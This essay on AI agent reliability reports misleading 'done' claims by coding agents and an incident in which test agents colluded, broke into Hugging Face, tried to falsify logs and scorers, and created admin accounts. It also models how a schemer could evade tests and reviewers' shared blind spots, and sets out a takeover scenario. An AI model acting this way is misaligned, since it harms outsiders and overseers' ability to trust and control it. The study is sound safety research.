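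The year isn't over, and the evidence so far is mixed. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often in METR's software tests than any other public model tested in the same setup. Sol's successor, Astra, had fewer minor problems in OpenAI's replay of past coding tasks. But those tasks were ordinary work, and Greenblatt's forecast is about work that pushes a model to its limits.

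*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tests his idea directly with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. Agents often left requested work undone and commonly gave misleading reports. The paper suggests that agents may never have learned in training the difference between finishing and claiming to finish. If the training tasks took so little effort that models always did what they reported, they would have begun reporting work they hadn't done only when the tasks became harder or more tedious.

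*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts misleading claims by type. Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved, including 110 that overstated how complete it was. In one case, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the contribution the user wanted to update hadn't changed. In another, tests passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but its code skipped part of the job for some database tables.

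These figures describe the mix of misleading claims, not how often agents make them. Some of the cases may also be honest mistakes, since an agent can upload work to the wrong place and believe it has finished. The direction of the errors fits Greenblatt's account, because an agent that was merely careless should sometimes report finished work as incomplete. But a collection of misleading reports may underrepresent such cases, since people have less reason to complain about them.

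The forecast looks uncertain, but it hasn't been proven wrong. The worst misconduct of the year came from agents trying to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data as proof.

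OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to study the agents' messages and reasoning: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Greenblatt, who was working with METR under contract. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared internal service. Within a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent", and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

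The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI.

The trouble began with tasks that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found 198 of these among the benchmark's 898 tasks. They made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason. Anthropic's models show a milder version of the same weakness. Greenblatt points out that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks, even when clearly instructed not to.

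Within hours, the ExploitGym agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing the exploit. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would also check a record of their actions and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't running that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to fool the check they expected, by looking for ways to alter the test, the scorer or their own records.

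The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Many agents already thought their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for stolen solutions and hoped to find out how the scorer worked. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By that classification, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's report describes the attack more simply, as an attempt to steal solutions.

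### What kind of judgment failed?

The agents' belief about the scorer was false, but they had fair grounds for it, because their instructions said that an answer obtained by any other method would fail. Some of their reasoning about risk was also quite careful. One agent dropped a planned experiment after estimating that it would help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining its own task.

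Other decisions were poor. Agents often had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and just hoped to find something interesting. One announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Another claimed to have proved a regular pattern from a few unexplained restarts of the agents' computers and told a whole team to prepare for the next one, which didn't come at the predicted time.

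More seriously, the agents gave weight to the wrong things. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (tricking a person into helping), and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. Yet both of these agents had been using systems they had no right to enter. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One wrote in its reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

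None of the agents told a person, and a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so. One of these had noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

Training helps explain this. After the incident, OpenAI searched earlier training runs and found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common as training went on. In one exercise, a model had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI had also trained models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases they learned to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. In the training run OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind rose sharply.

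The same habits appeared again after OpenAI interrupted them. In early July, OpenAI cleared an earlier message board and patched the flaw the agents had been using. Two days later, agents built a new board by a completely different method, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The old messages were gone, and the agent that founded the main new board wasn't following anyone's instructions to rebuild it. Similar models under similar pressure arrived at the same misconduct without needing a plan passed from one group to the next.

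### Agents that gave up their own chances

Several experiments on the board could destroy the attempt of the agent that ran them, but agents volunteered so that others could learn from the result. Some agents recruited volunteers who had little time left. One agent promised to run a risky experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent's attempt was already worthless and that the information would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have agreed.

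This counts against the hope in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* that such models will be too selfish to collude. It also makes it less clear what counts as scheming. Carlsmith defines a schemer as having a goal that extends beyond the current episode, and some of these agents arranged to send information to the board after their own runs had ended, when it could no longer help them. But they may not have had a lasting goal in any strong sense. They had learned to cooperate in training, many had little left to lose, and their cooperation was still aimed at a passing score.

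Cotra wrote that week that she had been wrong in five ways when she went into the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately, and that reports of agents leaving notes for one another were garbled or described agents finding files by chance. She had thought they attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. She hadn't expected them to sacrifice their own attempts, and she had never seen agents go to such lengths to cover up misconduct. The agents surprised her even though she was not inclined to play down the danger, having argued before that training on human approval could end with AIs seizing control of their own rewards.

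### Hiding from a program

The agents made little effort to hide from people. At least 20% of those in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. They also looked for ways past automated security checks that blocked their next step. But they did not disguise their written reasoning, so anyone who read it would have seen what they were doing.

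Some agents, however, gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files they submitted to Hugging Face, and one considered keeping a method to itself in case wider use led to a fix. The investigators found these cases rare and fairly weak, and OpenAI also reported little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

This counts against the idea that the agents were protecting a long-term plan. It is less reassuring about what they could do, because incident reviewers read the same records that the agents were learning to falsify. Reviewers would have had little trouble spotting falsified entries as obvious as the tests that METR found, but METR could not rule out subtler ones.

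The investigation has other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had shut down. They could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent, so they probably saw most of what happened on the board between July 7 and July 13. But the investigation didn't cover the period after that, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems. It also didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the researchers say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

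The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that some of the attackers were running, for most of the analysis. One of its agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without clearly saying it was malicious. Counts such as the 97 agents in 100 are therefore approximate. The researchers worried that Sol's summaries were too favorable to the attackers and made the attackers look better organized than they were. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies in Sol's work, but weren't confident they would have caught them.

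### Overreach, adversaries or a step toward takeover?

One reading is that the agents simply took their task too far. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes a description of the incident as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI that seeks success at its task by means nobody intended. Most of the evidence about motives supports this reading. OpenAI also calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. In its later tests, models attacked outside infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI gives its customers.

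But calling the motive ordinary doesn't make the conduct less adversarial. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. From Hugging Face's point of view, hundreds of attackers shared discoveries, divided up the work and kept going for days. Some of the attackers knew they shouldn't be there.

The incident therefore also supports a second reading, in which poor judgment produced coordinated adversarial conduct. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents in the first half of 2026 were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries than at work that is easy to verify. On its own, this would support the weak-schemer claim, but the agents at Hugging Face made up for much of the weakness by working together, so no single agent had to carry a long plan from beginning to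 end. They tested one another's methods, which made a mistake by one less likely to ruin the effort. Some volunteered to find out by trial what none of them could foresee. An agent with a large budget took over the notes of one whose time was running out, then handed out hundreds of assignments.

Their weaknesses did limit what they achieved. By July 13 they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, and none of those on the board had discovered that they didn't need one. Adding more copies of similar models hadn't corrected this shared mistake. But the break-in harmed Hugging Face whether or not the larger project succeeded. Weak judgment may keep attackers from gaining anything without preventing harm to outsiders.

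Cotra gave the most alarming reading of the incident. She felt it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In the older cases, typically, a single agent had edited a test or looked up an answer. She thought another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of this within about six months. More advanced models might then join the operation and weaken the company's monitoring while the company handed over more of its work to them. If governments and armies also came to depend on these systems, the agents could eventually seize power.

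"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has defined the scale. The incident went far in scale and cooperation, but not very far in secrecy or in holding on to power. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent thought the errors came from an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. An operation meant to survive discovery would need a better understanding of what its opponents were doing. However, OpenAI's responders later had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created in the company's systems, so some agents had gained the kind of access that such an operation would use.

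The disagreement is largely about how easily agents like these could turn from deceiving a scorer to deceiving people. Cotra thinks they could have done so if human investigators had been the obstacle. METR suggests that the agents may not have disguised their reasoning because they had learned that it doesn't affect their score, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. OpenAI is now expanding its monitoring and its use of training rewards that discourage misconduct. If future agents learn that their scores depend on what human reviewers notice, they will have a motive to deceive people that was mostly missing in July.

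## Which failures can be forecast

People who rely on an AI system may want to know how often it will fail, which tasks it will fail on, and how bad the failures will be. Someone who can forecast one of these can't necessarily forecast the others.

Suppose a system fails on 5% of its tasks at random. Over 10,000 tasks it will very probably fail between 450 and 550 times, so its owner can plan for the total. But nobody can predict which tasks to check, and the owner can't tell from the total whether a typical failure is a spelling mistake or a deleted database. Another system might fail just as often, but only on tasks that involve time zones. Its owner could avoid nearly all the failures by giving those tasks to someone else. The random system has an error-incoherence of 0.95, and the other has 0.

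A scheming system could be almost impossible to forecast until people learn its goal, and much easier afterward. If investigators discovered that an agent wanted to weaken a monitoring system, they would know to inspect its changes to that system, even if those changes were rare. Before that discovery, a clean record might only mean that the agent was waiting. People who know an agent's goal may still not foresee its method. Ajeya Cotra knew that agents cheat to pass tests, but she had expected a few separate escapes in the Hugging Face incident.

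### What a clean test record proves

For ordinary failures, the rate is the easiest of these things to forecast. The 3/n bound on a clean record follows from the chance of passing n independent tests in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a system that fails each test with probability p. Setting this chance equal to 5% gives the bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 representative trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. But at that rate, a million uses would still produce about 1,000 failures. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

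Very low failure rates take a lot of testing to establish. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an industrial standard whose strictest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. To support a claim of meeting that requirement by testing alone, a developer would need about 300,000 trials with no failures. US aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours without such an error to confirm.

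The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of real tasks involve something the tests never include, such as an expired password on a live system, and that the AI fails on 20% of these. They alone would cause 2,000 failures per million uses, twice the supposed maximum, and another million tests of the old kind wouldn't find any of them. If a share w of real use falls outside what the tests cover, then

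highest plausible rate ≈ (1 − w) × 3/n + w

because the system might fail every time in the situations nobody tested. With 3,000 clean trials and w = 1%, this comes to about 1.1%, or 11,000 failures per million uses. Tripling the number of trials would lower it only to about 1.03%.

### Forecasting from real conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by building them from records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that people had with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted the misbehavior. OpenAI applied the same idea when it replayed its own staff's coding tasks, the test that produced the low rates for Astra and Sol.

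For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at how the model had behaved with users. Across this release and two earlier ones, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When the rate of some misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time.

The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browsing tool while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the large errors came from technical differences between the replay and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

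A much simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was no better than this on average, because many of the rates had hardly changed. But it was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and a developer would most want a warning about those large changes.

The main results come from chats, where the model writes only one reply. Agents are harder to replay because they read files and run commands, and the files may have changed or disappeared since. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They let this simulator consult the original session, a copy of the code, records of past tool use, and read-only network services. A judge model then mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from perfect imitation.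 Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%.

Outside researchers can do something similar, though less accurately, with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat, compared with 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data.

Replaying old conversations also can't show how a model will behave in uses people haven't thought of yet. And it usually misses very rare failures. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in a replay of a million.

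### Extrapolating to rarer failures

One way to forecast a failure is to measure how close the system has come to it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query produces a given bad output, even if the model's actual reply was harmless. They then track how the highest of these probabilities, p, rises as the number of queries grows. They find that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

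For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 3.1 for 10,000 queries and 2.0 for 100,000, which means chances of about 5% and 13%. A tester who had never seen the bad output could therefore predict that some query would produce it fairly often.

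Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, mostly requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. These misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This is useful for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but too imprecise for a developer who needs to know whether to expect 2 incidents or 20. The method fits a line to only the ten riskiest test queries, so a few unusual ones can skew the forecast. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones.

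Forecasts can fail when the riskiest test queries don't represent the riskiest ones in deployment. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), on toxic prompts from WildChat, extrapolation underestimated the highest deployment risk for all eleven models tested. The paper suggests training models so that their worst cases follow a more regular pattern and are easier to forecast.

A different approach is to make the rare behavior common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with altered, less safe versions of a model. Suppose the altered version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. The original's rate is then about 0.1 × 1/100,000, or one in a million, and a tester can estimate this without sampling millions of replies. The estimate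 covers a particular query, so testers still have to think of the right queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses part of that problem by searching for prompts that make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources, then estimating how often ordinary prompts would do the same. It tested the method on ten open-weight models and two frontier models.

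All these methods need someone to specify the bad behavior in advance, so they are better suited to forecasting harmful chemistry answers than failures of judgment that nobody has listed.

### Can people learn where a system fails?

A user who knew where a system tends to go wrong could check those cases and trust the rest. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people learn where an AI goes wrong, using a factory game. An AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective, and players could either accept its answer or have the right one computed. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and neither earned nor lost anything for computing, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

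In one version, Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. One player first learned to distrust small red circles, was surprised when Marvin also failed on small blue ones, and then worked out that color didn't matter. Players did worse when the rule for its failures had more parts or the objects had more features. They could still improve when Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of the objects covered by the rule. But when it also failed on 15% of all other objects, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to 50%.

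This suggests that erratic errors are hard to learn even when they follow a strong tendency. The game may exaggerate the difficulty. Because Marvin made errors on both sides of the rule, accepting its answer on a "safe" object earned only about 1 cent on average, so players had little to gain from getting it right. But the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players, so ordinary users may learn more slowly than the results imply. Users may also have to relearn where a model fails after an update, since even a more accurate model can fail on cases where they had learned to trust it.

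People usually guess what else an AI can do after seeing it do one thing, not after watching it repeat the same simple task dozens of times. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 of these guesses. Each participant estimated whether a model would answer one question correctly, saw how it answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, a small language model could predict their guesses fairly well.

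The researchers used that small model to predict what people would expect, then compared those predictions with the answers of eight AI models. GPT-4 matched expectations best when users would rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. At a 99% threshold, GPT-4 came last, although the scores were close (0.379, against 0.392 for the best model). Its successes led people to trust it on questions it then got wrong.

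Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that models at the time could solve hard college mathematics and still fail at basic arithmetic. Lexin Zhou and others had written in *Nature* in 2024 about errors on easy tasks. GPT-4 and its contemporaries are now obsolete, and newer models no longer make many of their mistakes, but the way people generalize from a model's performance on one task to its performance on others may have changed less.

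Even so, a recent experiment didn't find that people react especially badly to mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, and its errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

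The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. A risk-neutral bidder who expected the tool to keep making errors at the same rate would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. People's bids therefore fell by 6 cents, while that bidder's would have fallen by 20. But people had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the AI's.

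The bids measure how much people were willing to rely on the tool, not whether they knew which diagrams it would get wrong. Anthis and colleagues suggest that how clearly users can see a system's limits may matter more than how strange those limits are. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but this doesn't confuse people. By the same reasoning, lopsided competence would be less of a problem if the gaps were stable and easy to describe.

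### Ability profiles

If people struggle to see the pattern, a statistical model might do better. Zhou and colleagues rate how much each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science, and understanding what other people believe. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. They had a language model rate 16,108 questions, and estimated each AI's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. An AI with an ability of 2 on one scale will probably fail a task that demands 4 on that scale, even if its other abilities exceed what the task demands.

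They then trained a predictor to forecast success on individual questions from these ratings. Its AUROC was 0.84 for familiar kinds of task, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A predictor that used only the words in the question fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, no better than guessing. The ability-based forecasts of the overall success rate also stayed accurate, with an average calibration error of about 4 percentage points in the hardest setting.

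This is the most promising evidence that a lopsided system's failures can follow a pattern that experts could learn. But the models are now old, and for the most accurate of them, OpenAI's o1, the AUROC on new benchmarks was only 0.71. The questions were also ones a computer could grade, and few required an agent to act and adapt. Such a profile might predict whether an agent can write a database command, but it would be much worse at predicting whether the agent will check which database it is deleting.

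### Measuring agents

For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, researchers at Princeton tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. The researchers measured the consistency of the outcomes as the average of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the success rate on a task. This is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores only 0.36.

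Consistency was low across all the models, and the newest were not reliably more consistent than older ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Most agents handled simulated technical faults well, but some were sensitive to harmless changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

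The agents also rated their confidence after each task. In recent models these ratings matched the actual success rates more closely, which is more direct evidence of better calibration than the system cards provide. But a model's ratings can be well calibrated without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and its rating is always 80%, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. On the customer-service tasks, newer models' ratings generally distinguished successes from failures better than older models' ratings did. On the general assistant tasks there was hardly any improvement, and some of the latest models did worse.

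How badly agents fail is harder to forecast than how often they fail. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of these failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm but a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 failures in 1,000 cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The average cost is about $1,010, but someone who studied 100 failures would have about a 90% chance of seeing only $10 failures, and would then estimate the average at $10.

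The Princeton researchers therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score. In the customer-service tests, newer models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. But each model was run only 130 times, five times on each of 26 tasks. Even if none of those runs contained a severe violation, the true rate could be above 2%, and repeated runs of the same task provide less information than runs of 130 different tasks would. The damage from a failure also depends on things outside the model. PocketOS got its data back because its hosting company kept separate backups, which no test of the agent could have predicted.

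### When the system knows it is being tested

Statistical forecasts rely on the assumption that a system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which doesn't hold for a system that behaves strategically. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should use game theory to work out what a misaligned system would gain from passing a test.

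In their example, a company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and releases it only if it never writes vulnerable code. It then does 10,000 real tasks. Beforehand, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to plant vulnerabilities in real use. The value of a clean record depends on how such an assistant would behave:

| Behavior of a misaligned assistant | Chance it passes | Vulnerabilities if released | Chance of misalignment after passing |
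|---|---|---|---|
| Plants one in 1% of tasks, whatever happens | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| Plans ahead but can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| Plans ahead and always recognizes a test | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

The middle row follows from a short calculation. An assistant that can't recognize tests has to choose one probability p of planting a vulnerability, which applies to tests and real tasks alike. The number it can expect to get away with is

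(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

which is highest when p = 1/1,001. It then passes all the tests about 37% of the time and plants about 10 vulnerabilities if it does. With 10,000 tests it would still pass 37% of the time, because it would be more careful, but it would plant only about one. Testing still limits the damage, then, even when it often fails to expose the culprit.

If the assistant always recognizes a test, the company learns nothing when it passes. The company can also learn nothing if the assistant only sometimes recognizes a real task, from evidence that no test could fake. The assistant can behave perfectly until it sees such evidence, so no number of tests will catch it. But if tests often contain signs that they are tests, the assistant may risk misbehaving whenever it sees no such signs, and more tests can help to expose it.

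Such behavior doesn't require deliberate planning. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured how fast digital organisms reproduced in particular test episodes, trying to stop them from evolving to reproduce quickly. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in the tests and quickly everywhere else.

Current models are very good at recognizing ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of standard test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also concluded in the *International AI Safety Report* that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often,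 which made testing before release less reliable.

A model that can recognize a test when asked doesn't necessarily reason about being tested while it works. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test. But it reasoned about how its overseers would check or grade its work in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. In OpenAI's replays of real conversations, all measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use. This is a strong reason to prefer replays to artificial tests, at least for chats.

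Even recognizing 98.9% of tests might not be enough for a schemer. It would miss 11 tests in 1,000, and if it misbehaved in all of them, the company would catch it. To be safe, it would have to act only on very strong evidence that a task was real, and know how strong its evidence was. A system with weak judgment might misjudge that evidence, which gives the weak-schemer claim some support. But the same system would also make honest mistakes. A company that rejected every assistant that wrote code with a vulnerability might have nothing left to release. If the company tolerates a failure rate of 1%, a schemer can plant vulnerabilities at about that rate, as long as they look like ordinary bugs.

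## Which failures humans can catch in time

People can stop a failure nobody forecast if someone notices it before the harm becomes permanent. Sometimes the harm happens too fast for that, as when an agent deleted the PocketOS database in nine seconds. When there is time, the usual safeguard is review, and a company worried about one reviewer's mistakes may add more reviewers. The extra reviewers help less if they all miss the same failures.

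### Three reviewers

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of an AI system's failures. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. If a share s of all failures falls in the blind spot, and each of k reviewers misses a share m in total, then

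share that gets past everyone = s + (1 − s) × [(m − s) / (1 − s)]ᵏ

With m = 10%, s = 5% and three reviewers, this comes to about 5%, or 50 times as many failures as before. A hundred reviewers would do no better, because they would all share the same blind spot.

A schemer that knew about the blind spot could aim every attempt at it, and nearly all of them would get through. But finding the blind spot takes judgment, since reviewers don't announce what they have overlooked. If a schemer finds it one time in five and otherwise gets through no more often than an accidental failure, about 24% of its attempts succeed. This drop from nearly all to 24% supports the weak-schemer claim, although 24% is nearly five times the accidental rate.

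A system can also fail in ways that reviewers miss, even without looking for gaps in their checks, if its training rewarded write-ups that graders didn't realize were misleading.

Whether reviewers notice a problem also depends on whether the errors are scattered or consistent. If an erratic system failed 100 times, the three reviewers would miss about five failures and catch the rest, so they would know they had a problem. If a system makes the same error 100 times, there is a 95% chance that the reviewers can see it and will catch it almost immediately, and a 5% chance that it falls in the blind spot and they miss it every time. The average number of missed failures is the same, but the reviewers get no warning if the repeated error is in the blind spot.

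### Do separate reviewers share blind spots?

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that teams working independently would make independent errors. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two American universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, then ran every program on a million random test cases.

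Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 we would expect if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people make mistakes on the same parts.

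Voting would still have helped a lot. The average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. By the paper's failure counts, at least two of three randomly chosen programs would have failed on the same test about 37 times, compared with about once if their failures had been independent. A vote among three programs would therefore have removed about 95% of the failures, while the theory predicted more than 99.8%.

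The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the researchers accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with generating many programs from one specification. Versions written by the same model could easily share more faults than versions written by students at two universities.

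There is some evidence of this for language models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

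Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers right, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form, 51% to 41%.

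These models are now old, and the evidence on overlapping mistakes comes only from multiple-choice tests. Goel and colleagues didn't establish why the overlap grows. Still, a company shouldn't assume that AI reviewers from three developers are close to independent.

### Crashes and malicious faults

Distributed computing, the study of machines that work together over a network, has an exact way to distinguish an accident from an adversary. Suppose n machines keep copies of a database and must agree on every change, but up to f of them may fail. Nobody can tell a slow machine from a dead one, so the system has to go ahead once n − f machines have replied. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f machines.

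If failed machines simply stop, one machine in common is enough to prevent the groups from making contradictory decisions. So n − 2f must be at least 1, which means

for crashes: n ≥ 2f + 1

A malicious machine can tell each group something different. Up to f of the machines in common may be doing this, so there have to be at least f + 1 of them to guarantee that one is honest. This means

for arbitrary faults: n ≥ 3f + 1

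Tolerating one fault therefore takes three machines if faulty machines only crash, and four if they may also send false messages, which is called an arbitrary fault. Tolerating three faults takes seven machines in the first case and ten in the second. A machine that sends contradictory messages by accident also counts as an arbitrary fault, so tolerating erratic AI systems may take the larger number too.

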